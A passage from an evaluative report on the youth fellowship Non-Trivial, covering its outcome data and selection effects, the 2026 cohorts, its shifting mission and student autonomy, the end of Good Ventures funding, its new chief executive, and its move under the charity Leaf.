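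The figures for 2023 fellows and for finalists appear to come from an impact survey that Non-Trivial sent to 454 people, of whom 164 (36%) replied. Alumni with good news to report are often more willing to answer such surveys. If that happened here, the true shares are lower, but estimating how much lower would require answers from some of the 290 people who did not reply.

The fundraising page lists the 57% under "proven outcomes", but the figure doesn't show that the fellowship helped anyone get into a university. As with the summer camps, selection could explain the result. Non-Trivial chose its fellows with puzzles it describes as SAT-like, so they were likely to have high SAT scores and get into selective universities anyway. Timing is a further problem for the 2024 fellows' figures, which probably come from the exit survey of a cohort that began in July, after most universities had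 made that year's offers.

Comparing fellows with finalists looks more promising. Non-Trivial surveyed 278 finalists from 2024, 142 fewer than completed the Finalist Program. These were probably the finalists who did not go on to the fellowship, since the gap is close to the number of fellows selected that year. But they had lower SAT scores on average, so one would expect fewer of them at top universities anyway, and the 20% figure represents only four out of 20 people.

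As with the camps, it would be fairer to compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff. Where many applicants are about equally strong, Non-Trivial could also award the last places by lottery. A few years later, it could ask both groups what they were studying and whether they were working on a major global problem. Their answers would relate more closely to the programme's purpose than the names of their universities.

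To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in some outcome, the study would need nearly 400 people in each group, more than all the fellows who had graduated by the end of 2024. A larger effect would require fewer people. If 5% of near-miss applicants and 25% of fellows went into AI safety or biosecurity, about 50 people in each group would be enough. Non-Trivial could reach that number over a few years if it kept in touch with the applicants it turned down. Since fellows now come from the four-week Research Foundations Program, the study would measure what the fellowship adds to that programme. Measuring the effect of the foundations programme itself would require a separate study.

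### The 2026 programmes

In 2026 the Research Foundations Program accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants (13.9%). Of those, 417 (78%) finished, a completion rate 7 percentage points higher than in 2025. The median puzzle score of those accepted was just below the 99.9th percentile for adults, higher than in any earlier cohort, even though the organisers had excluded dishonest applications. Applications had fallen far below the first year's 25,000, but Non-Trivial reported in July 2025 that the number of very high scorers had risen 3.5-fold in a year. That suggests its outreach was reaching fewer people but targeting them better.

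The fellowship then took 137 people from 26 countries, 3.6% of the original applicants, and 125 of them finished their projects. They rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.2 out of 10. Winners received $42,000 in scholarships, and fellows received another $21,000 in project grants. Both programmes were almost exactly the same size as in 2024, when 420 people completed the Finalist Program and 132 the fellowship. Running the two cost about $300,000, though this figure may leave out some overheads. In 2023, Non-Trivial had put the annual budget for the fellowship alone at about $1 million.

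## Changes in aims, funding and leadership

In 2022 Non-Trivial aimed to introduce talented teenagers to the core ideas of effective altruism. In October 2023, in *Two positions at Non-Trivial*, it described its mission as building a community to solve the world's most pressing problems, "which we believe are currently existential risks like advanced AI". An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. By December 2024 Non-Trivial was emphasising "self-directed research" on a topic that interests the student.

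McIntyre wrote both of the later statements for adult readers of the EA Forum, so he was not simply describing the work differently to adults and teenagers. But he may have had donors in mind, because the December text was a fundraising appeal, written as Non-Trivial was losing its main funder.

The programme changed less than these descriptions did. Fellows had worked on a wide range of subjects. Of the seven projects that Non-Trivial gave as examples in December 2024, two dealt with possible global catastrophes, none dealt with AI, and others covered climate change and the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Non-Trivial may have picked them for variety, so they are a poor guide to what most fellows chose.

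Effective altruism also remained part of the teaching. A participant in the July 2024 cohort wrote that the eight weeks began with lessons on rationality and effective altruism. A donor who had met fellows and finalists through work at 80,000 Hours commented on the December appeal that Non-Trivial seemed to have given them either their first exposure to the movement's ideas or their first meaningful chance to apply them.

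Non-Trivial's hiring criteria changed more. In 2023 it wanted a program associate who was enthusiastic about reducing existential risks, and it considered experience in AI safety or biosecurity a bonus for the head of fellowship. When it advertised for a chief executive in July 2025, it asked for someone who enjoyed teaching opportunity cost, counterfactual reasoning and Fermi estimates (rough calculations from simple assumptions), and did not mention existential risk. The 2022 course had also included counterfactual reasoning, so Non-Trivial kept its methods longer than its stated ranking of problems.

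Non-Trivial and Leaf still count involvement in the movement as a success. In 2026 they reported that more than 40 of their alumni had roles at effective altruism or AI safety organisations, and that their application forms had produced over 15,000 newsletter subscriptions for 80,000 Hours and five other groups.

### Intellectual autonomy

Non-Trivial uses "intellectual autonomy" to mean that participants form their own views about the ideas they encounter, particularly those associated with effective altruism. This is different from being free to pick a topic, because a student can freely choose AI safety after hearing only one side of the argument.

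The worry is that adults with firm views about which problems matter are advising teenagers, judging their work and paying them scholarships. A 16-year-old who wants the prize money and knows that the organisers rank advanced AI first has a reason to choose AI, whatever they think of the arguments. Applicants try to guess what the organisers value, as the rejected applicant did in the 2025 number game. In 2023 the incentive was explicit, because a fellow working on dengue could not have won the separate AI governance competition.

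In December 2024 Non-Trivial reported that it had reviewed its programme for this problem. As a result, it rewrote the worksheets and curriculum, made the prize criteria neutral between causes, added more criticism of effective altruism, and held events and Discord discussions about that criticism. It did not say what the review had found wrong or which criticisms students would now read.

The new prize criteria are probably the most useful of these changes, because they remove a reason to pretend to agree. Adding criticism helps less if staff select objections they already know how to answer. Topic prizes also returned in 2026, when partner organisations supported a new $7,000 pool of special awards alongside the much larger main ones.

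Non-Trivial made participants' autonomy a target for 2025 and planned to measure it by how strongly they agreed with the statement "I felt empowered to choose the problem I research". This would identify students who felt pushed into a topic, but not those who had been persuaded without noticing.

The participant from July 2024 chose biosecurity, citing the COVID-19 pandemic and an interest in public health and medicine, and proposed new rules for private laboratories. Biosecurity was one of Non-Trivial's focus areas, but these reasons sound like the student's own. The student does not mention any criticism of effective altruism in the account, though the cohort may have started before Non-Trivial made all of its changes.

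The 2023 prizewinner who moved towards AI safety planned to work on that "or whatever's high impact while still being fun", which does not sound rigid. Both accounts come from people who enjoyed the fellowship, and someone who felt pressured would be less likely to write about it in public.

In 2026 Non-Trivial received no reports, through its feedback form or anonymously, of harm tied to content, ideology or relationships between participants in its Research Foundations Program. This is mildly reassuring about serious harm, because distressed participants could complain anonymously. It is much weaker evidence that students formed their own opinions, because those who adopted their teachers' opinions too readily would not usually regard that as harm. Participants who dropped out may also have been less likely to give feedback.

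Jamie Harris, Leaf's former managing director, wrote in *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (2024) that there was anecdotal evidence from a 2022 residential programme of some of the feared risks of school outreach, including signs that the material was overwhelming.

A better test would be to ask participants before and after the programme which problems they considered most pressing, and to have them write the best objection they knew to the organisers' view. Leaf has part of this information, having reported in *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* (2026) that 82.5% of its students had changed their views on the most pressing global problems. Without knowing which way those views moved or why, readers cannot tell whether the students were persuaded by good arguments or deferred to the organisers.

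### Open advocacy or restraint

Some people would rather Non-Trivial argued openly for its views. In its 2021 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for programmes that covered effective altruism or related ideas. If the organisers believe that a problem threatens everyone and needs more capable people, then keeping quiet about it to a talented 17-year-old who is choosing a degree does some harm. Harris argues that without help, able pupils tend to default to careers that their families favour or that carry status, or to the problems most prominent in the media. Students can also discount an opinion more easily when they know that their teachers hold it.

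The arguments for restraint are that the participants are young, that money is involved and that the organisers may be wrong. Non-Trivial wrote in 2023 that the most pressing problems were "currently" existential risks, which leaves room for the ranking to change. A student who chooses a degree to suit that ranking may still be affected by the choice after the organisers have changed their minds. Students who haven't worked through the objections may also drop the idea when they first hear them at university, in which case the advocacy would have achieved little even by the organisers' own standards.

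These two positions can be combined if staff explain what they believe and why, and students gain no money, places or praise by agreeing. Removing the movement's name from descriptions of the programme does much less for students' autonomy. After the fellowship replaced the course, someone removed the phrase "introducing core ideas in effective altruism" from the EA Forum's wiki entry. The edit did not give students more freedom, and a parent who looked up the programme there would have learned less about it.

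### Good Ventures' exit

Open Philanthropy remained the main known funder after the 2022 grants. Its *Non-Trivial — Fellowship Program* (2023) describes the first grant below as part of its work to grow the community focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy gave the same reason for a much larger grant that October. Both grants therefore came from a budget for catastrophic risks, even when fellows chose to study something else.

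| Funder | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $315,894 | May 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | £1,019,088 (about $1,264,691) | October 2023 |
| Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | $916,374 over two years | April 2025 |

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was withdrawing from a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It said that rapid expansion had left it overstretched, and that its leaders wanted to focus on fewer strategies that they believed in more and had time for. It also said that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that it did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

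The announcement did not name the areas. That August, however, Open Philanthropy recommended a $180,000 "exit grant" for the SPARC summer camp (*SPARC — General Support*, 2024). Non-Trivial told its readers in December that Good Ventures had stopped funding high school programmes altogether, so the decision was not specific to Non-Trivial.

In comments on *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), the EA Forum post that shared the announcement, Good Ventures co-founder Dustin Moskovitz wrote that they had pulled back where their conviction was low and the "pain potential" highest. He added that energy, attention and political influence were more limited than money, and that he could not separate himself from responsibility for grantees. His examples included research on digital minds and insect welfare. The same reasoning could apply to programmes for minors, though this is an inference, since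 one serious incident could hurt a child and take up a great deal of a funder's attention.

Non-Trivial's lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy still wanted someone to fund it. In a statement for the December appeal, the grantmaker wrote that the program filled a neglected niche and that Open Philanthropy's estimates suggested it met the cost-effectiveness bar "for this kind of outreach work". The appeal did not include the estimates, and the bar for outreach may differ from the bar for other grants. Even so, the endorsement makes it unlikely that poor performance caused the exit.

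The exit left Non-Trivial with what it called an unexpected funding gap of about $360,000 for 2025 and $1 million for 2026, although it already had enough money to operate through most of 2025. With the $360,000, it could have accepted 150 fellows that year instead of 50 and offered 300 more places in the Research Foundations Program.

Few other funders within the movement could have replaced Good Ventures. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that use the principles of effective altruism, made 40 grants totalling $1.4 million in 2024 (Besceli, 2025, *Marginal funding at EAIF*). Non-Trivial's funding needs for 2026 would have taken up about 70% of that total.

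The last grant in the table reduced the immediate pressure. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025) describes it as operational support. The grant averages about $458,000 a year for two years, which would cover a little over half of Non-Trivial's annual budget, which was £600,000 (roughly $800,000) by July 2025.

By then Non-Trivial had also found a new major funder, Carina Initiatives, which committed to paying for most of its budget through 2027. The commitment depended on Carina's confidence in the next chief executive, which gave it considerable influence over the succession. If the money from both sources arrived evenly, it would cover a budget of that size until about spring 2027.

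### A new chief executive

In July 2025 McIntyre announced that he was moving to AI safety work and would remain an active board member, alongside Eirin Evjen and Jona Glade. The new chief executive would earn £75,000 to £95,000 and have two years to triple Non-Trivial's impact. By November, McIntyre was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), developing projects to strengthen the field of AI governance. The move was consistent with the view of AI that he had presented as Non-Trivial's in 2023.

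Jonah Boucher, a former high school teacher who already ran Leaf, succeeded him. The EA Infrastructure Fund had given Boucher $15,000 in July 2022 towards tuition at Harvard's Graduate School of Education. Longterm Wiki's *Tuition support at Harvard's Grad. School of Ed* gives the purpose as designing "learning experiences that spread EA ideas". On his EA Forum profile, Boucher now describes his work as helping teenagers explore how they can lead "impactful, fulfilling lives". The grant's wording is closer to open advocacy, although people often write grant titles to suit the funder.

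Boucher probably took over between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Applications for the job closed on 31 August 2025. *What Leaf learned about cost-effective talent development* (2025), which followed Leaf's summer programme, still described him only as Leaf's managing director and listed Non-Trivial as a place to refer alumni. By the time Leaf reported on its winter 2026 cohort, he was handling strategy for both organisations.

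### Leaf and the move under its charity

Leaf runs five-week online courses for teenagers, on subjects including the mathematics of morality and the dangers of AI. It began in Britain in 2021 with a residential programme for 16 pupils, and Harris took over the following year. In 2023, three months after a residential fellowship, he and Michael Noetel compared participants with applicants who had narrowly missed a place, adjusting for differences between the two groups. Non-Trivial still needs a comparison of this kind.

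They found some positive changes, but fewer than Harris had hoped for given the cost, and he stopped prioritising residential programmes. He also concluded that online programmes, including Non-Trivial's fellowship, had already identified some of the most promising participants and given them comparable value. This conclusion supports McIntyre's choice of an online format, but Harris based it on a few promising individuals and did not test Non-Trivial's fellowship in the same way.

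Leaf had been the less financially secure of the two. Around the end of 2024, in *Leaf's past successes and uncertain future*, Boucher asked for £70,000 to keep it operating and expanding for another 6 to 12 months. Leaf then became a registered US charity and received money from Carina to run programmes through summer 2026. In winter 2026 it introduced sliding-scale tuition. About 40% of families paid nothing, but the fees still exceeded the cohort's direct costs.

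Non-Trivial had earlier relied on the legal status of its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, which also sponsored visas for Non-Trivial's foreign staff. In 2024 other projects were preparing to leave Effective Ventures. Zhang (2024), in *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024*, reported on a fund that planned to leave, and Longterm Wiki records a grant in May 2024 towards the costs of separating from the charity's US arm. It is unclear when or why Non-Trivial left.

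In 2026 Non-Trivial moved under the charity Leaf Inc., but the two kept their programmes separate. Boucher works full-time leading both, with advice from McIntyre, Harris and Joy Weirsum. Harris is also one of two managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which has historically been Leaf's main funder, so someone else there would need to judge any new application from Leaf.

Leaf and Non-Trivial already shared a funder and a chief executive when Leaf referred 43 graduates of its winter courses to Non-Trivial's 2026 Research Foundations Program. Twenty had not applied to Non-Trivial on their own. Non-Trivial had rejected the other 23, then accepted them after they did well at Leaf, which suggests that its application misses some able students. The two organisations plan to reach a combined 1,600 students in their main programmes over the next year, about twice as many as in 2026.
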